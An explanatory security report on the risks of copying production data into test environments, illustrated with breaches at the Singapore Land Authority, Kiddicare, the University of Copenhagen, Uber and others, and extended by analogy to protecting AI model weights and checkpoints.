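# Production Data in Development and Test Environments, and the Same Risk for AI Model Weights

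## Production systems, test systems and model weights

The production environment is the set of live systems that serves real users and holds the authoritative data. Engineers build, test, rehearse and debug the same software in separate non-production environments. These work best with realistic data, and the easiest way to get it is to copy the production data. This report uses the term "production copy" for real data held outside its authoritative location. Such copies are usually less well protected than the original, and thieves have repeatedly stolen them.

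Developers of large AI models have a version of the same problem. Their most valuable file is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and some testing and study of the model requires a machine with the weights loaded. Outsiders know little about how many such machines exist.

### One database in five places

A small online shop, for example, has a database of the names, addresses and order histories of a million customers. The database and the live website that reads and writes it make up the shop's production environment. An engineer who wants to add gift vouchers starts in a development environment, perhaps her own laptop, with a dozen invented customers. Once the code runs, she moves it to a test environment, a complete installation with its own database, where colleagues and automated checks look for faults. The shop then tries the vouchers in a staging environment, which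 resembles production as closely as the shop can afford, before releasing them to customers. Later, the voucher page starts crashing for some customers with an apostrophe in their surname, and another engineer sets up a debugging environment to reproduce the crash. The quickest way to reproduce it is to load the records of the customers who saw it.

Developers have more reason to use real data as software moves from development towards production. A dozen invented customers are enough for writing code, but they won't show how the site behaves with a million, and they probably don't include a name with an apostrophe.

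Real organisations separate their systems less clearly than the shop does. In IT Brew's *When a test platform fails*, John Pettit, the technology chief of the consultancy Promevo, complains that people "blur the line between the test and staging". He also thinks "test" is a dangerous word. In his view, a publicly reachable server that holds a company's passwords and connects to its data is not a test system, and he would guard it like production.

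Official rules are similar. The Australian Signals Directorate, in its *Guidelines for software development* (2026), tells organisations to segregate the environments and to keep production data out of non-production ones unless these are at least as secure as production. An American control, which myctrl.tools reproduces as *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data*, bases the protection of a development or test system on the sensitivity of any live data it contains. The US tax authority, the IRS, is stricter about tax records and says agencies should generally avoid live data in tests and use dummy data wherever they can.

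In *Personal Data Breaches*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says it still commonly finds test systems that teams have forgotten, left open to the internet or run with relaxed safeguards. It adds that a test system can be riskier than production even when the data are identical, because development tends to involve extra contractors, different cloud providers and code that nobody yet trusts.

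### Weights and checkpoints

A model's weights are, in the description CBS News gives in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts. Training is long and machines fail, so engineers save the state of the model at intervals. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and each checkpoint includes the full weights as they stood at that moment. One training run can leave many of them behind. A checkpoint from near the end may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. (Engineers also use the word for the finished file that a developer releases.)

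The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the space each one takes. This report uses a round figure throughout:

$$10^{12}\ \text{parameters} \times 2\ \text{bytes per parameter} = 2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{TB}$$

The 2 TB figure is an estimate, not a measurement of any particular closed model. It assumes two bytes per parameter, which is a common format, but real files mix formats. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) instead uses the actual files of several published models. The largest, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1,560 GB, and some of its numbers take roughly half a byte each. A trillion parameters stored entirely at half a byte each would need only 0.5 TB.

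Two terabytes fit on a portable drive and take about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. That is only a small obstacle to a thief, but a defender could notice a transfer of that size. In its report on securing model weights, the American research institute RAND (2024) counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender. One way to use this advantage is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody has stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. At 10 GB a day, a 2 TB file would take 200 days to get out. The shop's data lacks this protection because a million customer records at a kilobyte each come to only 1 GB, which could leave unnoticed in an afternoon's ordinary traffic.

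Nobody can recall data or weights once a thief has copied them. After a theft, the shop can reset its customers' passwords but can't change their birthdays. A developer can't reset stolen weights either, and the thief can run them without an account that the developer could close. RAND names only two other things the thief needs, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations). In 2024 RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word). The thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how a competitor could then reuse the model, train it further or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost.

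A developer's safeguards don't reliably keep working once someone else has the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights on purpose, and CBS News notes that people run these models on their own hardware, where their use is hard to observe, and can remove their safety constraints. A thief could do the same with stolen weights. The developer can train a better model, but the old one will still work. RAND has already counted one leading model, and arguably a second, that leaked irreversibly.

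Encryption protects weights better in storage than in use. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that computing an answer requires direct access to the values of the weights. The weights can therefore be stolen from a machine that is running the model, unless special hardware shields them while they are in use. That machine may consist of many processors. *Joint Effects* spreads the weights of Kimi K3 evenly over 32 processors, at 48.75 GB each, so a thief who copied the weights from one processor would have only 1/32 of the model. In what follows, a copy of the weights means a complete set, however many chips hold it.

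### Three failures with different remedies

A reported "breach of a test environment" can be any of at least three different events. They require different fixes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Suppose the shop's test server holds a full copy of the production database and somebody forgot to set a password. A stranger can download the million records without touching the live database. The direct remedy is to keep real data off the test server. The shop can mask the copy by replacing identifying values in a way that lets the software still run, or it can fill the test database with synthetic records that imitate real ones. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of model weights as a separate attack route. Its examples include checkpoints left over from training and a researcher's forgotten "temporary" copy.

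Now suppose the test server holds only invented customer records, but the engineer who set it up left a credential (a password, key or token that opens a system) in her code. The credential opens the cloud storage where the shop keeps its nightly backups. A thief who reads the code can go straight to the backups, as attackers did at Uber in 2016. Masking the test database would not help, but keeping the credential out of the code would, as would using one that expired quickly or opened less.

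An attacker can also use a test server to reach other systems. Suppose the server has invented customers and no stray keys, but it shares a network with production, and the same administrator logs in to both with the same password. An intruder who breaks into the neglected test server can capture the password and use it to enter the live database. To prevent this, the shop needs separate networks and separate credentials, whatever the test database contains. RAND classifies this risk as expanding illegitimate access, separately from extra copies and exposed credentials. The AEPD also refers to it when it describes test systems as gateways to other systems.

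A single attack can combine these failures, which is one reason people confuse them. But if an intruder came through the test network, cleaning the test data doesn't fix the weakness the intruder used. The same distinction applies to AI. A thief might copy a checkpoint from a research machine or find a key to the store of checkpoints. A thief might also break out of a sandbox, the isolated computer where an AI agent's commands run, and reach the weights from there, even if the sandbox itself contains none.

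### What each extra copy adds

The case against extra copies is mostly arithmetic. Number the places where the data exist from 1 to *n*, original included, and let $p_i$ be the probability that thieves take copy *i* within a year. Copy *i* survives the year with probability $1 - p_i$. If the thefts are independent, all the copies survive with a probability equal to the product of these terms, and the chance of losing at least one is

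$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

A stolen file cannot be taken back, and a second theft of the same file adds little harm, so the right measure is whether at least one theft occurs.

Give the shop's live database a 0.5% chance of theft in a year, and each of ten production copies in test systems a 2% chance. These numbers are invented. Then $P = 1 - 0.995 \times 0.98^{10}$, or about 18.7%, against 0.5% for the live database alone. Some variations on the same numbers:

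| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Live database alone | 0.5% |
| Live database and ten test copies at 2% each | 18.7% |
| The same, but with a live database that nobody can steal | 18.3% |
| Live database and five test copies at 2% each | 10.1% |
| Live database and ten test copies, all at 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Live database and ten test copies at 2% a year, each deleted after a month | 2.2% |

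Perfect security for the live database barely reduces the risk. Raising every test copy to the standard of production, as the Australian rule requires, reduces it a great deal but still leaves the shop with almost eleven times the risk it would have with no copies. In this example, prompt deletion reduces the risk more than either measure, assuming that the risk builds up evenly over the year and that the engineers do delete the copies. Different inputs would change the ranking, so the table illustrates how the formula behaves but does not estimate actual rates of theft.

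The weak assumption is that thefts are independent, which is most obviously false when one credential opens several copies. Dependence can raise or lower the total risk. If the only way to steal any of the ten test copies is to get a single key that opens them all, then either all ten are stolen or none are. With a 2% chance of an attacker getting the key, the total risk falls to about 2.5%. This is a fair argument for keeping copies in one well-guarded store, and RAND advises AI developers to centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems.

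But suppose the key itself is on ten test machines, each with a 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is back to 18.3%, and now any leak exposes all ten copies. If the same key also opens production, the risk to the live database rises from 0.5% to 18.7%. RAND describes malware that did something similar, taking passwords from one machine's memory and using them to open others. However the copies are linked, the chance of at least one loss lies between the largest single $p_i$ (2% in the example) and the sum of them all (20.5%).

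### The same count for AI developers

The formula holds for model weights as it does for the customer database, but one of the shop's remedies isn't available. The shop can test its voucher page on invented customers, but a developer can't use invented weights to find out how its new model behaves, because a model with different weights is a different model.

However, a test of a model doesn't always need its own copy of the weights. Many tests only send the model questions, so they can use an inference server, a machine that has the weights loaded and answers requests. A hundred testing programs can share one server, just as a hundred web pages can query one database. So the number of tests a developer runs doesn't reliably indicate how many copies it keeps.

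Security specialists have sketched where copies of the weights are likely to be. RAND considered five environments in which models need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for withstanding the most capable state attackers. It would confine every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights to a weight enclave, an isolated network with tight limits on what may leave it. Training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and research into a model's inner workings would take place inside the enclave, while experiments that AI models themselves carry out would take place outside it.

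Neither list has a separate entry for evaluation, debugging or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults before others do). Whether this work involves a copy of the weights depends on the task and the developer's setup. How often do the systems that frontier developers use to evaluate, red-team and debug their models hold a full set of weights? How well do developers guard those systems compared with the ones that serve customers? How much of the work could they do without the extra copies?

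## How real data gets into test systems and is stolen there

Software teams were copying customer databases long before large model weights existed, so much more is known about what happens to copied databases than to copied weights. Most accounts start with a sensible request from an engineer. Sanson (2017), in *Breach Case 4*, a post for New Zealand's privacy regulator, explains that real records tempt software testers because they are readily available, include the variety of cases a test needs, and are numerous enough.

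In *AI strategy blind spot*, Singh and Bidasaria, who work at the database company Oracle and at Tools for Humanity, describe the same habit among companies that build AI features. A developer who wants to fine-tune a model on realistic data, or to check its outputs, copies production data because that is usually the fastest and easiest option.

Debugging is the best reason to use real data, because an engineer can't invent a record that triggers a fault such as the shop's voucher crash until she knows the cause. But it justifies using only the few records that crash the page, and only until she has fixed the fault.

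In ITPro's *794,000 Kiddicare customer details stolen in data breach*, the security researcher Graham Cluley sees nothing wrong in principle with using real data on a test site, provided the site is at least as hard to steal from as the live one. He objects that companies are more careless with their test sites. If he is right, it matters a great deal which production safeguards also protect the copied data.

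### Five ways to make a copy

Several safeguards protect the shop's live database. A list of accounts determines who can read which tables, and a log records who did. Encryption makes the stored files useless to anyone without the key. A schedule deletes records that the shop no longer needs, and a named person is responsible for all of this. Hardly any of these safeguards are part of the customer records, so an engineer who copies the records to a test system has to rebuild the safeguards there or do without them.

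The simplest way to copy production data into a test system is a database dump. An engineer runs a program that writes every table to one large file, along with instructions for rebuilding the database. She then runs the file on the test server, which is called restoring the dump. The program reads the data as an authorised user would, so anything the database encrypts only on disk is readable in the file. The test server needs its own accounts, and if several colleagues are waiting for access, she may well create one account that can read everything and give them all the password. The production log may record the dump, but not what people later do with the copy. The dump file is another copy of the data, and it can easily stay in a downloads folder after she has restored it.

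Some applications encrypt their most sensitive fields, such as identity numbers, before storing them, so those fields remain encrypted in the dump. But the test version of the application can't read them without the key, so the engineer has a reason to copy the key as well.

Cloning a disk copies everything on it, including things nobody thought about. Cloud providers make it easy for an administrator to take a snapshot of the live server's disk, create a new disk from it, and attach that disk to another machine. Unlike a dump, the clone includes the database's accounts, but later account changes in production don't carry over to it. When an employee leaves and the shop closes her account in production, her old password still works on the clone unless both machines check logins against a central list. The clone also contains the live server's configuration files, which often hold credentials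 for other systems.

A subset is a smaller copy. The program that extracts it starts from chosen customers and follows references from table to table, so that each order comes with the customer and products it refers to. If the engineer instead took every hundredth row of every table, some orders would be missing their customers, and the site would fail on those orders. If she takes 10,000 of the million customers, a theft affects 1% as many people, but it is no less likely to happen. Those people may not be typical, because engineers want rare cases, which might be customers with disputed payments or the longest order histories. When a customer asks the shop to erase her record, the shop also has to check whether she is in the subset and erase her record there.

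Test data go stale, so a team may refresh them on a schedule, for example by restoring the latest backup to the test server every Sunday night. A refresh that replaces the whole copy also removes any records deleted from production during the week, but one that only adds new and changed records leaves the deleted ones in place. Because nobody has to request a scheduled copy, nobody has to justify it or say when it will no longer be needed. The copy may have no owner once the engineer who set up the schedule leaves, and if the schedule breaks, the last copy stays on the test server.

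The fifth way is to hand the data to a contractor. Sanson describes two New Zealand cases in which software developers took copies of their clients' data back to their own offices. An attacker hacked one developer's system, which could have exposed the data. The other developer forgot to delete the data and uploaded it to a public website with the finished software. Sanson counts these as near misses because neither led to serious harm. In both cases the client had lost control of who could read the records and when they would be deleted.

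Handing data over can leave another copy on the system used to transfer it. Cristello (2026), in *2026 Data Breaches*, a monthly review for the data protection company PKWARE, describes a theft from Educational Testing Service (ETS), the contractor that runs California's statewide school assessments. ETS moved student files through a file-transfer site, and somebody with a compromised login copied files from it between 22 May and 18 September 2026. ETS's notice covers everyone enrolled in the previous three school years, and press reports also include some students who left as early as 2006. ETS hasn't said how long the files had been on the site. Secure transfer protects files only in transit, so they still need to be protected or deleted after they arrive.

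### How common it is

BetaNews' *Over half of enterprises suffer data breaches in non-production environments* reports on a survey by Perforce, which sells data-masking software. Of the organisations surveyed, 86% allow exceptions to their data compliance rules in non-production environments, and 54% have had sensitive data breached or stolen there. At 74%, the volume of sensitive data in these environments had grown in the year before the survey.

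These figures are high, but they are hard to interpret because BetaNews gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions. An organisation that "allows exceptions" may let every team copy the customer database, or it may have let one engineer load twenty records once. The 54% also has no stated time period. Assuming constant risk, it corresponds to about 7.5% of organisations a year if respondents were considering the last ten years, or about 32% a year if they were considering the last two.

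BetaNews also presents the breaches as a result of the exceptions, which the percentages can't establish. That would require a comparison between organisations that allow exceptions and the 14% that don't. Nor do exceptions mean that an organisation has no protection. In the same survey, 66% mask stored copies of their data. If all the percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 52% of the organisations mask some data and allow exceptions too. (The survey also found that 68% see a lack of solutions for data privacy in AI environments, which is convenient for a company that sells such solutions.)

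Some respondents worried that protecting the data slows down software development (32%) or affects the quality of the software (36%). These worries help to explain why the exceptions exist, since a team with a release date has an obvious motive to ask for one.

Cristello's review has a similar limitation. Three of the five breaches he selected for October 2026 happened in a copy of the data, but only one of those three was in a software test environment. His employer also sells a remedy. It is reasonable to conclude from these sources that copies of production data are common and that thieves find them, but how many organisations lose one in a given year is unknown. Individual cases are more useful for understanding how the thefts happen.

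### Singapore's test data from 1998

The Singapore Land Authority (SLA) has one system for registering property titles and another for lodging property documents. IBM supports and maintains both, and also managed the cloud environment where developers tested them. The SLA's *Security Incident Involving an IBM-managed Cloud Environment* (2026), a statement of 3 July, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to a dataset in this environment.

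The dataset existed only for development and testing. It dated from 1998 and was updated periodically. SLA had intended it to contain only mock and anonymised records based on real property ownership and lodgements. After the intrusion, SLA discovered that the dataset also held the names, national identity numbers and property addresses of about 70,000 people. The agency wrote that "this information should have been anonymised but was not."

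Lee and Chen (2026) report in *Personal info of 70,000 people compromised in data breach involving SLA’s vendor* that IBM told SLA about a security incident on 12 June and about possible access to personal information on 15 June. SLA made the theft public 18 days after the second notice. By then it had identified the people whose information was in the dataset and had started to notify them. IBM revoked access to the environment, and SLA reported the theft to the police and the data protection commission.

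SLA told the two reporters that the data had been encrypted, but it did not explain how the intruder had obtained them anyway. The intruder may simply have used an account or program for which the system decrypts the data automatically.

Andre Low, a member of parliament, asked how real names got into a dataset of mock records. Pillai (2026), in *Oral Answer by Senior Minister of State for Law Mr Murali Pillai*, replied on 5 August that SLA was still investigating. There are at least two possible explanations. The people who built the dataset in 1998 may have started from real records and missed some when they anonymised them, or a later update may have added a batch that nobody had anonymised. SLA has said that most of the addresses are out of date because the dataset goes back to 1998. This is only weak evidence for the first explanation, because an update from, say, 2005 would also contain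 plenty of old addresses by now.

Low also asked when anyone had last audited the environment against the government's data security rules. Pillai answered that the two land systems undergo regular audits, most recently in 2025, but he didn't say whether that audit included the test environment. If it did, the auditors either missed the data of 70,000 real people or weren't told to look for it. Otherwise, the claim that the data was "mock and anonymised" may have gone unchecked for a very long time.

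A copy kept for 28 years, as SLA's was, will probably outlast the staff who made it and anyone's memory of how they did it. SLA could not have been using a modern cloud environment in 1998, so somebody must have moved the dataset at least once, and each move was a chance to check what was in it. Keeping a copy longer also raises the risk of theft, just as keeping more copies does. If the chance of theft is 2% a year, as the earlier example assumed for each of the shop's test copies, the chance of at least one theft in 28 years is $1 - 0.98^{28}$, or about 43%.

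Lee and Chen could not establish whether SLA or IBM was responsible for the dataset, and Pillai said the government would decide on contractual action once it had established the facts and "respective responsibilities". Computer Weekly's *Breach of IBM-managed environment exposes personal data of 70,000 in Singapore* (2026) makes the general point that real data in a test environment are at greater risk when a third party operates it.

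The test environment had no connection to SLA's live systems, so the property register was unaffected. This separation did not protect the 70,000 people, because their data was in the test environment itself. Their old addresses may be of little use to a thief, but their identity numbers remain useful because people generally keep them for life.

### Kiddicare and the University of Copenhagen

In 2016, customers of the British parenting retailer Kiddicare received text messages that seemed to come from a Kiddicare website and invited them to take a survey. Some complained, but the company's first investigation suggested that nobody had breached its systems, according to ITPro. A security company then traced the telephone numbers to a test website where, according to Sanson, Kiddicare had used real customer data in November 2015. The thieves had taken the names, addresses and telephone numbers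 of up to 794,000 customers, but no payment details.

Kiddicare found out about the theft only because the thieves used the stolen data. Copying data leaves the original intact, so nobody notices anything missing, and investigators who focus on the live systems will find nothing wrong with them. A company therefore needs to know that a copy exists before it can check whether that copy has leaked.

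The University of Copenhagen detected the intruder itself, on 20 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack on University of Copenhagen exposes data of 525,000 people* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into a test environment and obtained records on about 525,000 people. The records included full names, national identity numbers, telephone numbers and personal email addresses, according to the university's notice, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Copenhagen University Breach Compromises Data on Half a Million People*.

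Cristello adds details from a later version of the notice, several of which match the weaknesses of the copying methods. The database was a copy that the university had last synchronised with its source on 13 January and still hadn't removed when it detected the attack 280 days later. The university hasn't said what the copy was for. A configuration error let the attacker in.

The university had encrypted the identity numbers, but the same attack compromised the information needed to decrypt them. The university hasn't explained how, but it has warned of a significant risk that someone can read the numbers. Test software that has to display or match the numbers needs access to the key, so this could be the problem with encrypted fields described above, or the university may have stored the key carelessly for some other reason.

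The copy also contained personal records that the university should no longer have held. It has to keep the information for examination certificates for 30 years before passing it to the National Archives, and it admits that some of the stolen records were older than that and that it had kept others unnecessarily. The university has about 47,500 students and staff, and the dataset covered about eleven times as many people. A test copy includes whatever has not been deleted from production, so deleting the unneeded records there would have made this one smaller. The university now says that it was "a mistake to store a dataset of this nature in a test environment" at all.

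The university has found no sign that the attackers reached the systems that run its daily operations. The theft still had consequences outside the test environment, because the copy included working door PINs for about 20,000 staff and student identity cards. The university restricted access to parts of the campus on 23 October and did not disclose the theft of the PINs until it had replaced them two days later. On 26 October it shut down several administrative systems because of what looked like a second attack. By the next day it had concluded that the activity was part of the first attack, but Help Net Security notes that some systems were still disrupted.

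### Alerts from systems that are supposed to be empty

An intrusion into a test system can also be minor. Two VPN providers each had a test system breached in 2026, and both report that the intruder found no customer data.

In January, somebody using the name 1011 claimed on a hacking forum to have guessed the password of a misconfigured NordVPN development server and taken more than ten databases, including keys for Salesforce, a customer management service. NordVPN disputes this. According to *NordVPN Says Breach Claims Involve Dummy Test Data* (Underhill, 2026), the company traced the files to a temporary environment it had created while trying out another firm's automated testing platform. NordVPN says it never signed a contract with that firm, never connected the environment to its own systems, and uploaded only dummy data, with no working credentials.

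If NordVPN is right, the intruder stole nothing of value because the test environment held nothing of value. Jain (2026), in *NordVPN Denies Alleged Salesforce Server Leak, Provides Proof of Security*, dates the trial to about six months before the claim, and NordVPN had not chosen the vendor. Leaving an abandoned trial where an intruder could reach it is a familiar kind of neglect, and the company had to spend time showing that what remained was harmless. If the trial had used real customer data, the same neglect would have led to a breach like Kiddicare's.

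TechRadar's *'No user data affected'* (2026) describes a breach of a Surfshark test system, an internal engineering server that human error had exposed to the internet. An outsider took program files and internal configurations, and also gained access to a second server, which relayed traffic but had no access to users' addresses or encryption keys. The breach also exposed some credentials. Surfshark says that none of them gave access to user data or the production systems that serve its users, and it had replaced or retired all of them by 5 September.

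Surfshark's monitoring picked up the first signs of the intrusion on 31 August. In its incident report, which CyberInsider dates to 9 September, Surfshark (2026) says the alert came from an isolated test environment with no user or sensitive data, so staff initially treated it as lower-risk and did not use their urgent procedures. They confirmed and contained the intrusion on 2 September. The company calls this gap "a key lesson".

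The decision was easy to defend at the time. Security teams can't investigate every alert at once, so they rank them, roughly by the chance that an alert is genuine multiplied by the harm the attack would do. Alerts from test systems score low on both. Engineers run unfinished code there, send a lot of artificial traffic and restart machines at odd hours, all of which can look like an attack. An attack on a system without real data also seems to do little harm. According to Surfshark, its staff were right that the system held no real data.

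But a team can only rank an alert by what it believes is on the system. SLA believed that its dataset was mock and anonymised, so an alert from that environment would have ranked near the bottom of a list like Surfshark's, even though 70,000 identity numbers were at risk. It is not publicly known whether IBM ranked it that way. Three days passed between IBM's first report to SLA and its warning about personal information. The team may have expected only mock data, but an ordinary investigation would explain the delay equally well.

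Even a small chance of error can change the ranking a lot. Suppose the shop believes that twenty of its test systems are free of real data, but two of them hold the full customer database. If an alert comes from one of the twenty at random, an average of 100,000 customer records are at risk, but the shop's staff would enter zero.

An alert is also a reason to doubt what the team believes about the system. Surfshark thought its server was isolated, but an outsider was on it. When one belief about a machine turns out to be false, the team has reason to trust its other beliefs less, including the belief that nobody ever loaded real records onto it. Somebody needs to check that the system is isolated and empty before the team calls the alert low-risk for those reasons.

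The harm from a two-day delay depends on how far the thief has got. The shop's 1 GB of customer records takes 80 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, so if the thief has already found the database, even an urgent response will usually be too late to stop the theft. A fast response helps while the thief is still looking around. It also helps after the theft, because the people affected can't protect themselves until someone tells them, and stolen PINs keep opening doors until someone replaces them.

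Surfshark has decided to raise its test environments to the security standard of production. The Australian rule requires the same of any test system that holds production data. A simpler first step is to find out what the test systems contain. Singapore's identity numbers have a fixed pattern of letters and digits, so a program can search a test database for them in minutes. A match alone is weak evidence of real data, because good mock data follow the same pattern, but the owner can compare the numbers with the live register. SLA must have done something similar after the theft to know whom to notify.

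## Keys left in code repositories: the Uber breaches

Thieves took data from the ride-hailing company Uber in 2014 and again in 2016, each time with a key that an engineer had left in code on GitHub, a website where developers store and share software. Searching Uber's test databases for real records would not have protected its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, describes both thefts in *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, a complaint that it revised in 2018 after Uber admitted the second one. Uber agreed to settle, so no court tested the FTC's allegations.

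Engineers put keys in code because programs have to log in too. The program that makes the shop's nightly backup needs to open the cloud storage when nobody is there to type a password. Its author can have it fetch the key from a separate, guarded store each time it runs, but pasting the key into the code is quicker. Her colleagues and the automated systems that build and test the code then get copies of the key. The repository, which is the project's folder on a site like GitHub, also keeps every earlier version of the code. If she later deletes the key, anyone with access can still find it in the history, so she has to cancel it as well.

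An Amazon access key, the kind Uber lost, is 60 characters in total, so no practical egress limit would stop it from leaving a network.

### The thefts of 2014 and 2016

Uber kept full and partial database backups, images of drivers' licences and many other kinds of files in Amazon's cloud storage service. Until about September 2014, according to the FTC, it let all its programs and engineers use a single key with full administrative rights to the store. One engineer posted a key with these rights publicly on GitHub, and an intruder used it on about 12 May 2014.

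The intruder could have opened anything but took personal data from only one file. The file contained more than 100,000 drivers' names and licence numbers, plus 215 names with bank account numbers and 84 with Social Security numbers. Uber discovered the theft in September, four months later, and wrote to 48,949 drivers in February 2015. In 2016 it found about 60,000 more affected drivers, and it finished writing to them that August, more than two years after the theft.

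The second theft came weeks later. This time the key was in a private repository, which only people with Uber's permission could read. Uber's engineers accessed it through their own GitHub accounts, which were generally tied to personal email addresses. Uber neither banned password reuse nor required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone).

The intruders said they got in with passwords exposed in earlier breaches of other companies. Trying such passwords on one site after another is called credential stuffing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Slapped with £385K ICO Fine for Major Breach*, which summarises the findings of the British data protection regulator, the ICO, the intruders used this technique to get the passwords of 12 Uber employees. They found the Amazon key through one of those employees' accounts.

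Between 13 October and 15 November 2016, the attackers downloaded 16 files. The FTC counts about 25.6 million names with email addresses, 22.1 million names with mobile numbers and 607,000 names with driver's licence numbers, all of American riders and drivers. The same person can appear in all three counts, so adding them would overstate the number of people. The Register's *Uber fined £385k by ICO for THAT hack of 57m customers' deets* (2018) puts the number of people affected worldwide at 57 million.

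Uber learned of the theft around 14 November, when one of the attackers wrote to demand a six-figure payment. If the FTC's dates are exact, the key still worked the next day.

Uber paid the attackers $100,000 through the company that ran its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting security faults. The Register reports that the money was for destroying the data, though Uber could not be sure that no copy remained. Uber did not tell its customers or the FTC, which was already investigating the security of the same cloud storage, about the breach until 21 November 2017, 372 days after discovering it. It later paid $148 million to settle with American states, and the British regulator fined it £385,000 and the Dutch regulator €600,000. In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time of the payment, of obstructing the FTC's investigation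 and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

### The stolen files were backups

In its complaint, the FTC says nearly all the personal information exposed in 2016 was in unencrypted database backup files in Uber's cloud storage. The intruders found the key to that storage in the developers' code. The FTC mentions no test database, so the complaint doesn't support the occasional claim that Uber lost its test data.

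Uber couldn't have masked the backups, because a company needs the real values to rebuild a database after a failure. A company has to protect these production copies instead, and delete them on time.

Uber may have failed to delete these backups on time. Riders and drivers had provided nearly all the stolen information before July 2015, so it was at least 15 months old when the intruders began downloading, whereas a company restoring a backup usually wants the one from the night before. The FTC also mentions unencrypted "database prune files" in the store. Pruning a database means removing records from it, so Uber may have used these files to keep records that the live system no longer needed.

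The complaint doesn't explain why Uber still had such old files, and neither do published summaries of the European penalties. Debevoise's *Uber Fined over $1.1Million by EU Data Protection Authorities* (2018), a law firm's review, focuses on how the British regulator thought Uber should have protected its accounts and keys. The Dutch regulator fined Uber for not reporting the breach within 72 hours, according to AKD's *The Dutch Data Protection Authority has imposed a penalty on Uber* (2019). Uber may have had a legal or business reason to keep the files, or it may have had no schedule for deleting them.

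### Breaking the chain

The intruders of 2016 had to pass five stages to get readable data. Uber could have stopped them at any one.

| Stage | Why the intruders got through | What would have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's GitHub account | A password exposed elsewhere still worked | A second proof of identity at login |
| Private repository | The account could read code containing the key | Access limited to code that the engineer works on |
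| Key | It was in the code as plain text | A program that fetches a temporary credential when it runs |
| Cloud storage | The key alone was enough to download the files | Narrower rights for the key, and a check on where requests come from |
| Backup files | Anyone who opened them could read them | Encryption with a key that the program's account cannot use |

According to Debevoise, the ICO criticised Uber for not forbidding employees to reuse passwords and seems to have expected two-factor authentication on GitHub. Two-factor authentication is much stronger because, if compulsory, it also protects engineers who ignore a ban on reuse. The intruders needed only one engineer with an exposed password. Suppose Uber had 500 engineers (an invented number) and each independently had a 1% chance of still using an exposed password despite a ban. The chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.99^{500}$,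 or about 99.3%.

The intruders had the passwords of 12 engineers, so limiting access to the repository would have helped only if none of the 12 worked on the code that contained the key. SecurityBrief UK reports that Uber later moved its code from GitHub to internal repositories. This stops engineers from opening the company's code with a personal GitHub account, but it doesn't remove a key that is already in the code. The move may even encourage engineers to be careless. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain a credential.

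Keeping the key out of the code would have protected it however the intruders got into the repository. A program can prove where it is running and receive a credential that expires within the hour, so its author has no key to paste into the code. Companies can also scan code for keys before engineers upload it. GitHub does this for many common types of key, but GitGuardian warns that keys from new providers are more likely to get through because it takes time to add their formats to scanners. Scanning is therefore useful as a backup for when engineers paste a key anyway.

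Uber tightened access to its cloud storage after the first theft. By about September 2014 it had stopped letting everyone share a single key and had begun to restrict access by job, and by about September 2015 it required multi-factor authentication for individual users. In November 2016 it still didn't require this for service accounts, which programs use. The stolen key belonged to one of these accounts, according to JURIST's *Uber fined by UK and Dutch authorities for data breach* (2018). A program can't read a code from a phone, but the storage service can require other evidence, such as proof that the request comes from the company's own network. Uber has since added multi-factor authentication for service accounts, according to SecurityBrief UK.

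The backups were also in plain text. Automatic encryption by the storage service would not have stopped a thief with a valid access key, because the service decrypts the data for any authorised account. Uber would have had to encrypt the backups with a separate key that the service account could not access.

Extra copies raise the risk of theft, but extra safeguards in a chain lower it. A thief has to get past every one, so their chances of failure multiply. If safeguard *j* fails with probability $q_j$, and the failures are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability

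$$q_1 \times q_2 \times q_3 \times q_4 \times q_5$$

Five independent safeguards that each fail one time in five would all fail together $0.2^5$, or 0.03%, of the time, compared with 20% for a single safeguard.

The multiplication is too optimistic for a real company, because a company that neglects one safeguard will often neglect the others. Uber had weaknesses at all five stages at once, but the FTC says it could have prevented or reduced the failures through "relatively low-cost measures". In a post for businesses, the FTC explains that the settlement it proposed in 2018 would require Uber to cover access keys and cloud storage in its privacy programme.

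### The same route in 2026

Kovacs (2026), in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*, reported on 13 October that intruders had used an employee's stolen credentials to enter Meta's repositories. They took code and personal data on about 1,500 people, most of them Meta employees in the United States.

Meta's repositories contained real personal data as well as credentials. According to Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta’s GitHub*, employees had uploaded the personal data by mistake and against company policy, and Meta replaced the credentials it found there after the theft. Meta says nobody breached its internal systems. If so, the intruders got no further than Uber's had when they found the Amazon key. Meta hasn't said what the exposed credentials gave access to or how long they remained valid after the theft.

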